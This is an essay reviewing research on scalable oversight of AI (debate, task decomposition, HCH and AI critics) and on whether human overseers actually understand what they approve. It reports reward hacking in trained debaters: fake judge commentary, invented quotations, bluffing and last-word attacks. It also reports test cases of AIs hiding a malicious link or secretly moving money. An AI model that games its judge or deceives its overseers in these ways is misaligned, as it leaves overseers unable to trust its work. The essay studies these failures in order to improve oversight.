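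Ninety-two people judged a debate in this way. Before reading it, 38 of them (41.3%) chose the true statement, and afterwards 53 (57.6%) did. Nineteen moved to the right answer and four moved away from it. The p-value was .028 after a correction for the number of tests, so chance alone would rarely produce so large a change. In the consultancy group of 80, the number who were right fell from 41 to 39. Yet the group's average confidence rose by 16 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 10 points in the debate group.

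Debate therefore improved people's accuracy, but not by much. Most of the gain came from people who had started with the wrong general belief. Their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, so more than half of them were still wrong. People could also easily get the final score of 53 out of 92 by tossing coins. It looks better than that mainly because the group started well below 50%. An engineer who relied on verdicts of this quality would sign many bad plans.

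Judges' confidence helps somewhat to identify the more accurate verdicts. When Carro and colleagues pooled the people who had judged debates alone with those who went on to discuss them, 61% were right overall, compared with 74% of those whose confidence was 75 or more. An overseer could sign only when a debate left her that confident. But she would have to be certain that it was a debate, because the consultancy group became more confident without becoming more accurate.

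These judges, too, mostly lacked information. In the debate about supersonic flight, one side mentions that Concorde entered commercial service in 1976, which largely settles the question for anyone who believes it. No software verified that claim, so the judge had to decide whom to believe. That is harder than reading quotations from a hidden story, but it didn't require following a long chain of reasoning. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their questions are structurally simple and that no domain expert checked the statements.

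They chose obscure topics partly because people tend to defend their beliefs more stubbornly on subjects they know well. Rahman and colleagues had run a similar experiment in 2025 on COVID-19 and climate change, which also compared judges who began with mainstream beliefs to judges who began as sceptics. Carro and colleagues report that the human judges in that study gained less from debate, though they also started from a higher score. This fits the idea that weakly held beliefs are easier to correct, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to establish it.

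An overseer of a very capable AI will also start with the belief that the AI is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 192 people difficult questions and let them talk to GPT-3.5, which answered 75% correctly by itself. The people who only talked to it scored 69%, significantly worse than if they had copied its answers. Others also saw a one-turn debate, in which the AI wrote an argument for each answer. They scored 73%, not significantly different from the AI alone. The debate may have reduced the accuracy lost by involving people, but there was no sign that people improved on the AI's answers.

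Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed data from Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching trial, in which people with an AI's help had beaten the AI alone. On the specialist exam questions, people were right most often when they sent the AI no messages, and each extra exchange was associated with slightly lower odds of a correct answer. The questions about long stories showed no such pattern. The exam results suggest that people answered what they already knew and otherwise took the AI's word, although hard questions may also have led to longer conversations, in which case the exchanges themselves may not have lowered accuracy. Someone who follows that strategy can outscore the AI as long as she knows some things it doesn't. As the AI improves, she contributes less, and if she knows nothing it doesn't, her approval is a formality.

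### Votes, discussions and AI judges

Asking several judges may help when a single judge is unreliable. Carro and colleagues tried four ways of doing this, with the following results for people.

| How people decided | Correct before the debate | Correct after it | Correct after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Majority vote of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Vote of three, weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
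| Discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Discussion with two AIs | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

Only the gains for people judging alone and for the two kinds of vote are statistically significant. The voting groups were assembled afterwards from answers people had given on their own. Voting also exaggerates whatever most individuals think. The people in those groups improved by 13 percentage points as individuals, while the groups' scores rose by 19. Discussion after the debate made almost no difference, although it left people more confident.

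AI judges are cheaper than people and can judge the millions of debates that training requires, so it matters whether debate helps them. In this study it mostly didn't. Without special instructions, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that just missed statistical significance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The researchers also used prompts to give AI judges true or false general beliefs, as a stand-in for human prejudice. With these prompts, two of the larger models gained significantly from debate and the others didn't.

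Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information. The larger models had probably seen these facts in training, so they had little to learn from the debate, and the small ones may have been too weak to assess the arguments.

Panels of AI judges did no better with seven members than with three. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. In panels of copies of one model, judges gave way to the majority, and those with the right answer switched more often than those with the wrong one. Discussion did help panels of seven judges drawn from different models, whose accuracy rose from 58% to 64%. Those judges also had different personas, so the variety of models may not explain the gain.

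### When debaters practise on the judge

A protocol that works with untrained debaters may fail with debaters trained by debate, because practising on the judge can teach them judge hacking, which means winning the judge's approval by exploiting the judge's errors instead of being right. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) gave the first evidence that such training can make a judge more accurate, but again the judge could not see the text.

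Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) describe a small experiment in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*. For ten programming questions, they had an AI propose up to twenty answers and kept the ones that did best with the judge. As they chose from more answers, the AI won more often but was right less often, even though the experiment involved no training. This effect disappeared when a critic could reply before the judge decided.

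Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested the same idea with full training. (In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, one AI's verdicts are the reward for training another.) They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged its solutions without knowing the correct answers. In the ordinary version, the judge read each solution and decided whether the answer was right. In the debate version, the model under training also learned to play a critic that tried to persuade the judge that the solution was wrong. The judge voted eight times, and if six votes accepted the solution, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25.

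In the ordinary version, the judge's approval kept rising while the solutions got worse. The model learned to insert commentary written as if by the judge or the critic, and by 60% of the way through training almost every solution contained some. With a critic, this commentary did not become widespread and accuracy stayed close to its peak. This stability matters because people who lack the correct answers cannot tell when to stop training.

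Peak accuracy on new problems was also higher with debate, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without it. A model trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that model and the one trained without debate. The percentage makes the improvement sound larger than it was, since the whole gap was under five points and debate closed about two of them.

The result also depended on a word limit. Without one, the critic's objections grew longer and it won almost every debate, because their length swayed the judge. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably hack the judge unless something restrains them, but they consider the limit a real drawback, because a critic may need more room to explain a subtle mistake. A critic could explain in 150 words that two flood crests will meet at the town, but would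 need more for an objection that rests on hundreds of small trade-offs between reservoirs.

In a further test, the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than fifty words. The critic began to bluff, for example by inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy nearly back to its level with the stronger judge, even though the solver's replies were full of capital letters and accusations and neither side explained the mathematics well.

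The critic also learned to be right more easily than it learned to be convincing. When the researchers trained it with the correct answers, it learned to tell good solutions from bad ones. When they rewarded it for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, it made only slow progress, perhaps because the judge was stubborn or inconsistent. This matters because debate can't teach a judge anything unless the AI can get across what it knows.

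*Research update* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment in which judge hacking got worse as training went on. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, an open model, and the judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. In the longer version, the critic first agreed that the solution was right, then attacked it in the final statement, when the solver could no longer answer. A stronger judge slowed this but did not stop it.

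Wells and colleagues blame the rules, under which the critic gained only by getting solutions rejected and always had the last word. The same was true in the main version of Kenton and colleagues' experiment, so the rules cannot be the whole explanation. The word limit and the more capable judge may account for some of the difference. Kenton and colleagues also point out that Wells and colleagues used easier problems, on which the model had little left to learn. Some of the difference may also be due to chance, because Wells and colleagues report only one training run for each protocol.

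Even so, the solver in that experiment kept improving, and with the weaker judge it ended up better than a solver trained without a critic. Giving its best solution still improved its chances, even when the judge would probably reject that solution. Debate could therefore produce a good planner for the river authority while also producing debaters whose arguments are worthless to a person deciding whether to sign. If the authority wants to use debates both to train the planner and to help the engineer decide, good results from training do not show that the engineer can rely on the verdicts.

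### When a critic is worth hearing

Researchers can test whether debate makes a judge's verdicts more accurate before training on those verdicts. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) did this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, using 976 programming problems, 120 visual logic puzzles, and debaters stronger than the judges. One AI proposed a solution, and a second AI, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. Because the critic could agree, neither AI had to defend an answer it believed was false. For comparison, other judges heard only from the proposer.

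The critic helped in three of the five pairings of debater and judge and made no difference in the other two. Where it helped, a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions rose by 7 to 16 points, mostly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. For training, this is more valuable than accepting more right solutions, because rewarding a wrong answer reinforces bad reasoning.

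Elasky and colleagues trace the difference to two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check what the critic says. In the pairings that improved, judges verified the solution themselves in nearly all the correct verdicts the researchers examined, with or without a critic. In one pairing that did not improve, the judge, gpt-oss-20B, did so in 67–82% of such verdicts with only a proposer, but in 16–31% when a critic was added. It had started to repeat the critic's claims instead of testing them. A human overseer could easily do the same when an AI critic sounds competent.

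Five pairings are too few to settle which condition matters. The same researchers, Elasky and colleagues, say in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post they rewrote in June 2026, that debate helps once the judge is above a certain level of ability. The two accounts may be equivalent if the more able judges are the ones who check. Neither account is encouraging about a judge who is far less able than the debaters and cannot check much.

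In 94–99% of cases, judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as judges who saw the whole exchange, so rebuttals rarely changed the verdict. In theory, most of debate's power comes from many exchanges that narrow a dispute down to something the judge can settle, but in these experiments the gains came from a single objection. The judge could see the entire problem and the proposed solution, so there may have been nothing left to narrow down. Still, these gains are stronger evidence that criticism helps judges than that debate does.

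### Letting the AIs settle it

If arguing encourages AIs to exploit the judge, perhaps they should try to agree. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this on graduate-level questions that two AIs had answered differently. In the collaborative protocol, each AI looks for the premise or step that the disagreement depends on, and may then keep its answer or adopt the other one. After up to five turns, a weaker AI gives the final answer. In the debate version, each AI has to keep its original answer.

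The judges were right 62.1% of the time after the AIs had tried to resolve their disagreement, 57.0% after each AI had explained its answer without seeing the other's, and 49.2% after a debate. One of the two AIs was always right at the start, so picking one at random would have been right 50% of the time. Debate therefore didn't help these judges choose between the two answers.

But 62.1% is also a little below the 64.6% the judges would have scored by always siding with the better AI of each pair. And the judges had almost no effect on the result. The AIs reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and one of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, then adopted their answer in 605 of 607 cases, so its accuracy mostly measured how often the AIs' agreed answer was right.

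Jiang and colleagues regard this insensitivity to the judge as a strength, because the protocol helped most when the judge was weakest. With a stronger judge, debate did slightly better. They also assume that the AIs are generally honest, and accept that both protocols are vulnerable if the AIs are not. But someone who has to answer for a decision wants to check that honesty, among other things. If the AIs that planned for the forty reservoirs tell her that they have settled their differences, she may have a better plan than a debate would have produced, but she has only witnessed their agreement. A record of the crux might still help her, since it would show where two capable planners disagreed and what led one of them to change its position.

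### Did the judges understand any better?

All these experiments score the judge's final choice, and a judge can choose correctly without being able to say why. One way to test her understanding is to ask her a question that the debate did not answer.

Carro and colleagues did something similar with another 89 people. Each person read a debate about one statement, then answered a question about a different statement on the same topic. For example, someone who had read about the American ban on supersonic flights had to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight that showed such aircraft could not be developed. A person who had concluded from the debate that supersonic airliners existed could infer that a commercial flight was more likely.

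Before the debate, 50.6% of people chose correctly between the statements they were about to read about. Afterwards, 58.4% chose correctly on the new question. The two scores come from different questions, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much anyone improved. The researchers therefore compared the final score with guessing. After correction for multiple tests, p was 1.0, so the experiment gives no good evidence that these people did better than chance.

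Carro and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the benefit of debate seems to carry over, because people who answered a new question had almost the same final score as people who answered the question they had read about. But the uncertainty in that comparison runs from about 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so the result is compatible with complete transfer and also with none. A few hundred more participants would have made the study more informative, as would asking everyone the new question before the debate as well as after it.

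Even a clear success would have shown only part of what understanding requires. To answer the new question, a person only had to accept one general fact, that supersonic airliners existed, and apply it to another case. She could have accepted that fact just because one debater was more convincing, without knowing why the airliners had failed commercially or being able to explain the ban to someone else.

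None of the other studies asked a person to explain the winning argument in her own words or to predict how the answer would change under different conditions. Elasky and colleagues studied how AI judges reached their verdicts, and found that some worked through the problem themselves while others repeated what they had heard. The training experiments measured whether the model's final answers were right, but a model can reach a right answer through flawed reasoning.

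This kind of test would not be hard to add. After the debate about the nearly full reservoir, someone could ask the engineer what she would do if the other tributary crested a day later, then ask the same question of a colleague who had heard only the verdict. If her answers were no better than her colleague's, the debate would have given her at most a reason to trust the plan, and she would have little to add when the town asked why she held the water back.

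## Does understanding every step give understanding of the whole?

A debate follows one line of argument and leaves most of the case unexamined, while task decomposition covers the whole case by splitting it into parts small enough for someone to judge. The river authority could assign each of the forty reservoirs to a different person, who could split the work further. But even if each part of the flood plan had someone who understood it, people might still not understand the plan as a whole.

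Iterated amplification turns decomposition into a way of training AI. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe a loop:

1. A person receives a question that she can't answer alone, and thinks of a smaller question that would help.
2. A copy of the current AI answers the smaller question. She may ask several more, each in light of the answers so far.
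3. She combines these answers into an answer to the original question.
4. The developers train the AI to give her final answer directly.
5. She starts again with the improved AI.

At first the AI answers at random, so she can only answer questions that need no help. The AI learns to copy those answers. With its help she can answer slightly harder questions, and the AI learns to copy those answers too. A second model learns to imitate how she splits questions and combines answers, so she doesn't have to produce every training example herself. If all goes well, the AI ends up approximating what an enormous team of copies of her would say. If everyone on the team asks ten questions, there are a million people at the sixth level below her.

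Christiano and colleagues tested the method only on puzzles. In one of them, a table matches each of 64 numbers to one of the same 64, and the AI has to say which number you reach after, for example, forty lookups in a row. This question can be split into two steps: find the number you reach after twenty lookups, then do another twenty from there. A short program, not a person, split the questions, and the AI learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. They acknowledge that this doesn't show whether people can split up interesting real problems.

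In recursive reward modelling, the person rates an AI's work instead of answering questions herself. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an AI that writes fantasy novels. Rating a whole novel takes a long time, so the person first trains simpler assistants that summarise the plot, check the spelling or assess how the characters develop. She uses their reports to rate the novels. Once trained, the novelist could help her rate something harder. As the chain grows, she leaves more of the details of the evaluation to AIs that she has come to trust.

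### Who in the tree knows the answer?

Researchers call the ideal version of the team HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". In HCH, a person answers a question with the help of a machine that perfectly imitates what she would say if she had the same machine. In effect she consults copies of herself, who consult further copies, and so on. HCH is useful for thinking about understanding because everyone in it is honest and as competent as she is, so any understanding that is still missing must have been lost by splitting the question among them.

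Suppose the engineer sits at the top of such a tree and asks whether the nearly full reservoir should hold its water. Someone at the bottom reads a gauge record and reports a travel time, perhaps without knowing that there is a town. Someone in the middle compares two travel times. The engineer may receive the answer "hold the water, because releasing it would be unsafe" or "hold the water, because water released now would reach the town at the same time as the other crest". Both answers are correct, but only the second would let her explain the decision or say what she would do if the other crest came a day later.

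She can ask why. But the first person who can connect two facts from different branches is the one who oversees both branches, and she can do it only if the answers that reach her still include both facts. If the people below have shortened "eighteen hours" to "the timing is acceptable", she can't notice that two acceptable timings coincide.

After training, there may be no tree left to examine. Christiano and colleagues describe the decomposition as "discarded as an artifact of training", and the AI may learn to treat the problem as a whole. They consider this an advantage because working on the parts separately is often much less efficient. But the AI can then give the engineer an answer that nobody has ever worked out in parts. To find reasons she can follow, she would have to start a new decomposition, which might lead to a different answer.

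### A thousand steps, each almost certainly right

Even HCH is only as reliable as its members. As with the long arguments in debates, if people judge each of 1,000 steps correctly 99.9% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they have only a 37% chance of judging every step correctly. In a flood plan, some mistakes would change the final answer, though not all of them would.

The obvious remedy is to have a second reviewer judge every step. Suppose that a mistake survives only if both reviewers make it. If each is wrong with probability p, and the correlation between their mistakes is r, both are wrong about the same step with probability

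p² + r × p(1 − p).

A correlation of 0 means that their mistakes are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means that they always fail together. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured such correlations in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, using questions on topics such as deceptive AI behaviour, bias and unsafe plans. The correlation was 0.41 between people and an AI, and 0.60 between two AIs from different companies. Putting these figures into the formula with p = 0.1% gives the following chances.

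| Who reviews the 1,000 steps | Chance that no mistake survives |
|---|---|
| One reviewer | 37% |
| Two, with unrelated mistakes | 99.9% |
| Two, with a correlation of 0.41 | 66% |
| Two, with a correlation of 0.60 | 55% |

The two lower figures are only illustrations. Shi and colleagues used hard questions that people and AIs each got wrong about a third of the time, and rare mistakes may be less correlated. But the table shows why adding reviewers helps so little when they tend to be wrong about the same things. HCH is an extreme case, since its members are all copies of one person. Leike and colleagues leave open whether mistakes grow from one round of training to the next, or whether AIs that look for mistakes can keep them small.

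A second reviewer also can't help with a step that nobody thought to include.

### Judging one step without seeing the rest

William Saunders and colleagues at the research organisation Ought (2020) tested whether people who each see a small part of an argument can judge the whole. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims, each backed by quotations from the review, and a second expert added quotations against each step. Other participants each judged a single step without seeing the rest of the argument. At least four people judged each step, and the claim passed only if every step did.

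With settings chosen afterwards to keep false acceptances rare, the method accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones, so it was right 69% of the time. People who saw only the claim did no better than chance. The result is fragile because participants disagreed so much about individual steps that other reasonable ways of combining their judgments lowered the accuracy to 59% or 55%.

The mistakes are more informative than the score. With one of the other settings, nine false claims passed, and in eight of them the judges had overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that Ebert was glad that a film's political message had spread despite a ban in China. The smaller claims were that the film makes political statements, that it criticises Chinese communism, that its reception was politically charged, and that Ebert was excited to see it spread. Ebert was excited by the film's artistic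 treatment of history, but together the smaller claims seem to support the false one. The second expert couldn't show the error with a quotation, because no sentence in the review mentions what the argument left out.

Some true claims failed because the evidence was spread too thinly. In one review, Ebert praises a film by describing the small humiliations its heroine puts up with before she snaps. The paragraph as a whole is clearly favourable, but no single sentence is strong evidence that the film is good. Ought expected larger trees to help with this, and more practice and simpler steps to help with the missing evidence, but had not yet tried any of these.

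Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found similar problems on a larger scale when they trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise novels (*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, 2021). A program cut each book into sections, the AI summarised the sections, and then it summarised the summaries until there was only one. During training, human raters compared each summary only with the text it directly condensed, so they could judge a summary of summaries without having read the book.

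For the final test, two people read each of forty popular books from 2020 and rated the AI's summaries out of 7. Over 15% of the best model's summaries received a 5 and over 5% a 6, but on average they were much worse than summaries written by people. They also scored lower than the summaries at any single level, because mistakes from lower levels had accumulated. In *Pride and Prejudice*, for instance, somebody asks a character for her hand in a dance. The chapter makes this clear but the passage alone does not, so the AI wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage. A rater who saw only the passage could easily have approved that summary.

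Wu and colleagues describe another problem that better ratings would not solve. Suppose one character in a novel slowly comes to resent another, and the author shows it in small details over thirty chapters. Each detail is too minor for a chapter summary, so the resentment never reaches the book summary, although it may be what the book is about. This can happen even if every chapter summary is good. Models can now read a whole novel at once, so an AI may no longer need to split it up, but a person without time to read it still does.

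### When the question disappears

Tests from 2026 give a clearer idea of which questions can still be answered well after being split into parts. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini divided each question into about nine parts. People answered the parts it was unsure of, and the AI combined everything into a final answer. The study compared this method with unaided people on the 122 questions where the AI was least confident.

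Splitting questions into parts helped when the parts were independent. On questions that require looking up and combining several facts, accuracy rose from 45% to 55%. On questions about long stories, it rose from 37.5% to 62.5%, but the AI left almost none of the parts to people, so this result is weak evidence about human judgment. On graduate-level science questions, the number of correct answers fell from six out of twelve to one. Most of these questions require a chemist to fit several constraints together, and the participants were not chemists. The AI sometimes answered every part with high confidence and still got the final answer wrong.

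The method did worst when the task was to detect deception in conversations and records, getting every case wrong. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click on a malicious link while giving gardening advice. GPT-5-mini divided this into ten questions about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away. In another case, an AI agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account, and the parts were about spreadsheet columns and payment checks. Nobody was asked whether the AI was behaving suspiciously, so a reviewer could have answered all ten gardening questions correctly without learning anything about the link.

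These samples are small, and Xu and colleagues propose the easy improvement of telling the AI to consider the purpose of the review when it splits a question. Shi and colleagues tried a version in which the AI explained how each part bore on the overall goal. People's accuracy over 3,957 questions rose slightly, from 62.5% to 64.5%, but on the questions that the AI got wrong when working alone, their accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. On one set of questions, about different cultures, the AI had already filled in 96% of the parts, so people mostly reviewed its answers. Shi and colleagues caution that they compared conditions without establishing cause. Still, the pattern weakens the case for redundancy. The correlation of 0.41 was for people working without help, and human reviewers will probably share more of the AI's mistakes if it splits the question and suggests the answers.

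AI agents increasingly split tasks into parts themselves. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) notes that when agents hand these parts to copies of themselves, the parts rarely come with a correct answer to check against. It proposes training the agent to score the parts itself. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the evidence for supervising the steps instead is best in mathematics, where each step can have an answer that someone can check on its own, and that open-ended work often lacks such answers.

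### Forty sound rules and one flood

The reservoirs show how a plan can fail even when every part is sound. Suppose two dams stand on different rivers that meet just above the town. Each dam may release up to 600 cubic metres of water a second, because the river below it can carry 800. The channel below the meeting point can carry 1,000. Water takes eighteen hours to reach the town from the first dam and six from the second. If the first dam starts releasing its maximum at midnight and the second does so at noon, 1,200 cubic metres a second reach the town at six in the evening and it floods.

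A reviewer who compares either rule with its own river is right to approve it, and a hundred reviewers would be right to do the same. Calculations based on error rates don't apply because nobody has made an error. The danger lies in the relation between the two rules, which no one was assigned to examine.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes the same kind of failure in AI safety research. Ten papers might each provide good evidence that a new AI is safe, and together seem to make an overwhelming case. But if they all rely on the same unproven assumption about how AIs behave, their combined evidence is much weaker. The paper argues that existing protocols, including amplification and recursive reward modelling, have no good way to combine uncertain findings that depend on each other.

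The way risks are related can greatly change the risk to the whole. Suppose that forty reviewers each correctly find that their reservoir has a 1% chance of overflowing this season. If these risks are independent, the chance that five or more reservoirs will overflow is about 1 in 20,000. If the reservoirs would overflow only together, in a single storm, it is 1 in 100. The forty findings are the same in both cases, so an engineer who has nothing else can't tell which figure applies.

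Mathematicians have long known that checking each step of a proof is not enough to understand it, even when every step is correct. In *The Foundations of Science*, Henri Poincaré asked whether understanding a proof means confirming that each of its syllogisms is correct. He thought most people also want to know why the syllogisms come in this order rather than another, and don't feel they have understood the proof as long as the order seems arbitrary to them.

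Hamami and Morris (2023), in *Understanding in Mathematics*, turn this into a definition. On their account, someone understands a proof when she can rationally reconstruct the plan behind it. She has to see what each stage of the proof is meant to achieve and why its steps are a sensible way to achieve it. Their account draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on how people plan their actions, so it extends naturally to a flood plan. The engineer would understand the plan if she saw that the odd gate settings keep the two crests apart. She wouldn't need to know how the AI found them. Hamami and Morris also argue that the account can show exactly where someone's understanding fails. A reader who can justify every step but can't say what a group of steps is for doesn't understand that part of the plan.

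In *Understanding, formal verification, and the philosophy of mathematics*, Avigad points out that mathematicians judge much more than correctness. They call some proofs explanatory and some concepts powerful, and philosophers loosely group such judgments under mathematical understanding. A person who checks one line can't make these judgments, because a single line is neither explanatory nor unexplanatory.

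A proof is valid if each of its steps is, so a reader who has checked every step can know it is valid without understanding it as a whole. But in a flood plan, two water releases that are each safe can be unsafe together, so reviewers who understand only the parts may approve an unsafe plan.

### Asking about the interactions

A defender of decomposition can say that the reviewers asked the wrong questions. A talk called *Iterated Amplification and Debate* splits the problem of defending a computer network into questions about attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how these attacks might interact. The river authority could likewise ask someone to consider how the dams interact.

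This solves the problem for two dams, but forty dams form 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three, and a flood may involve more than three dams. A good engineer would instead work out how much water will pass the town in each hour of the season and compare that with what the channel can carry. This covers every combination of dams, and people could divide the work among themselves.

So decomposition can deal with interactions if someone chooses the right parts. But choosing them takes much of the understanding that decomposition was supposed to supply. The engineer must already know that the danger lies in the total flow at the town, whatever each dam is doing. Leike and colleagues require the list of parts to be exhaustive, because an AI may do anything with an aspect of the task that nobody rates, and they suggest having another AI look for omissions. Christiano and colleagues expect that a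 sophisticated AI might also choose the useful questions. That could well improve the plan, but the engineer would no longer do the part of the work that best shows whether she understands it.

### Summaries, modules and single minds

Higher levels of a tree can contain things that the lower levels don't. The hourly flow at the town summarizes forty dams, and it shows the two crests more clearly than the 19,200 settings do. Wu and colleagues also mention that keeping the tree lets a reader who doubts a fact in the final summary trace it back to the original text. An engineer with a good set of summaries could explain the plan in outline and look up the details when asked. She could foresee failures that show up in the flow at the town, but not one that the summaries leave out, such as a jammed gate that changes the flow they are based on. Tracing wouldn't help her find that failure, because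 no summary would mention it.

Experts understand most large systems this way, as modules. A dam engineer needs to know how much water a gate lets through and how quickly it opens, but she can leave its hydraulics to someone else. Few people would say she doesn't understand the dam. This seems to me the most convincing defence of decomposition, provided it divides the system into modules like these.

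Explaining a plan module by module works when the modules affect each other only in a few known ways. People design dams and aircraft this way so that a fault in one part has limited effects elsewhere. An AI that searches for the best plan may find one that depends on thousands of small connections between reservoirs, and then the engineer could not safely consider any module alone. She could ask for a plan with simpler connections, though it would perform somewhat worse. She could then explain that plan one module at a time, and she would know where to look for trouble.

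Another reply is that every thinker works in steps. Someone who studies the reservoirs for twenty years also has one thought at a time and breaks large questions into small ones. If she can reach understanding this way, perhaps a tree of people can too. The difference is probably that she remembers. When she learns something about the second dam, she can connect it with what she noticed about the first dam a year earlier, even if she didn't think it mattered then. The people in a tree start afresh with each question and pass on only what seemed relevant at the time. Giving them more time and letting them write fuller answers would make the tree more like her, but each person would then have more to understand, which decomposition was meant to avoid.

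### Could the group understand?

Perhaps it is enough for the authority as a whole to understand the plan, even if nobody who works there does. Leike and colleagues compare recursive reward modelling to a company in which managers evaluate only the people who report to them. If everyone is very competent, the company can solve problems that none of them could solve or even evaluate alone. One could argue that the company understands its solutions, though Leike and colleagues don't claim this.

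A fair test of whether a group understands something is to ask it the questions one would ask a person. Suppose the householder asks what the authority would have done if the other tributary had crested a day later. The engineer asks a hydrologist about travel times and a gate operator about opening speeds, and together they work out an answer and the reasons for it. If they can do this for most such questions, it seems reasonable to say the authority understands its plan. HCH would also do well, since the person at the top can consult a new tree about the new question. Ought's participants would fail, because the method combined their probabilities but not their reasons.

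Foreseeing a failure is harder for a group, because someone has to raise the question first. In an ordinary organisation, the operators of the two dams might discover over lunch that one opens at midnight and the other at noon. In a tree they never meet, and the first person to see both their reports may have no reason to compare opening times. A group with better connections between its branches could avoid this, so the objection applies more to the tree structure than to the idea of group understanding.

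Group understanding might be enough to give the town an explanation, but it would not satisfy the tracing condition, which a single person has to meet. The engineer could read out the group's explanation at a public meeting, but if a householder asked a question the group had not prepared for, she would have to go back to the group for an answer.

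## Do AI critics help people understand, or only persuade them?

In AI-assisted evaluation, one person makes the whole decision with help from an AI. One AI produces a piece of work, such as the flood plan, and a second AI, or another copy of the first, writes a critique pointing out possible flaws. The engineer uses the critique to judge the plan. She may accept some objections, reject others and add her own before she decides whether to sign. If developers are still training the AI, they also use her verdict as its reward.

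The method relies on flaws being easier to confirm than to find. The engineer might never think to compare the releases from two dams on different rivers. If a critic tells her that both releases will reach the town at 6 p.m., she can check this in a few minutes and learn something new about the plan. But she might also accept an objection, or the lack of one, just because the critic sounds competent.

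### Real flaws and invented ones

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, one of the first large trials of AI critics, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. For example, one summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the kingdom was in a video game. People who saw up to eight of the model's critiques reported about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone.

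People who had the model's help might have reported more flaws only because they believed bad criticism. The researchers therefore had some people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Other people found that flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with the model's help. The summary writers judged about the same share of objections to be valid in both cases (73% and 71%), so the help did not make false alarms a much larger share of the objections.

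Saunders and colleagues found that the model was better at recognising a poor summary than at writing a critique that told a person what was wrong with it. They saw no sign that this gap was closing in larger models. An overseer relying on such a critic would hear about fewer flaws than the critic could detect.

OpenAI later built CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that criticises computer code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) explains how contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, described each bug, and then ranked critiques of the altered code. They therefore knew at least one bug that a good critique should mention. OpenAI trained CriticGPT on these rankings, and it found far more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about fifty minutes on each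 program.

CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. Its longer critiques included more real bugs and more invented ones. People who edited its critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone and included fewer invented ones, though still more than people who worked without it. They deleted its comments more often than they added their own, so they mainly helped by removing false objections. That takes some understanding, because a reviewer has to look at the code to see that an objection is false. But she doesn't learn anything this way about the parts of the program that the critic never mentioned.

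In another test, CriticGPT reviewed answers that a contractor had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, people who then reviewed the answer agreed in 24% of cases that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without a critique, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison somewhat overstates the critic's advantage, because the 24% covers only answers where it had reported a problem. The programs in the study were also short, and McAleese and colleagues did not investigate bugs that are spread over many lines and hard to explain, though a flaw in the flood plan could easily be of that kind.

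### Showing people the evidence or the verdict

By 2025, researchers were asking which kinds of help improve people's judgment. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that raters who are "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI, which could cancel the benefit of involving them.

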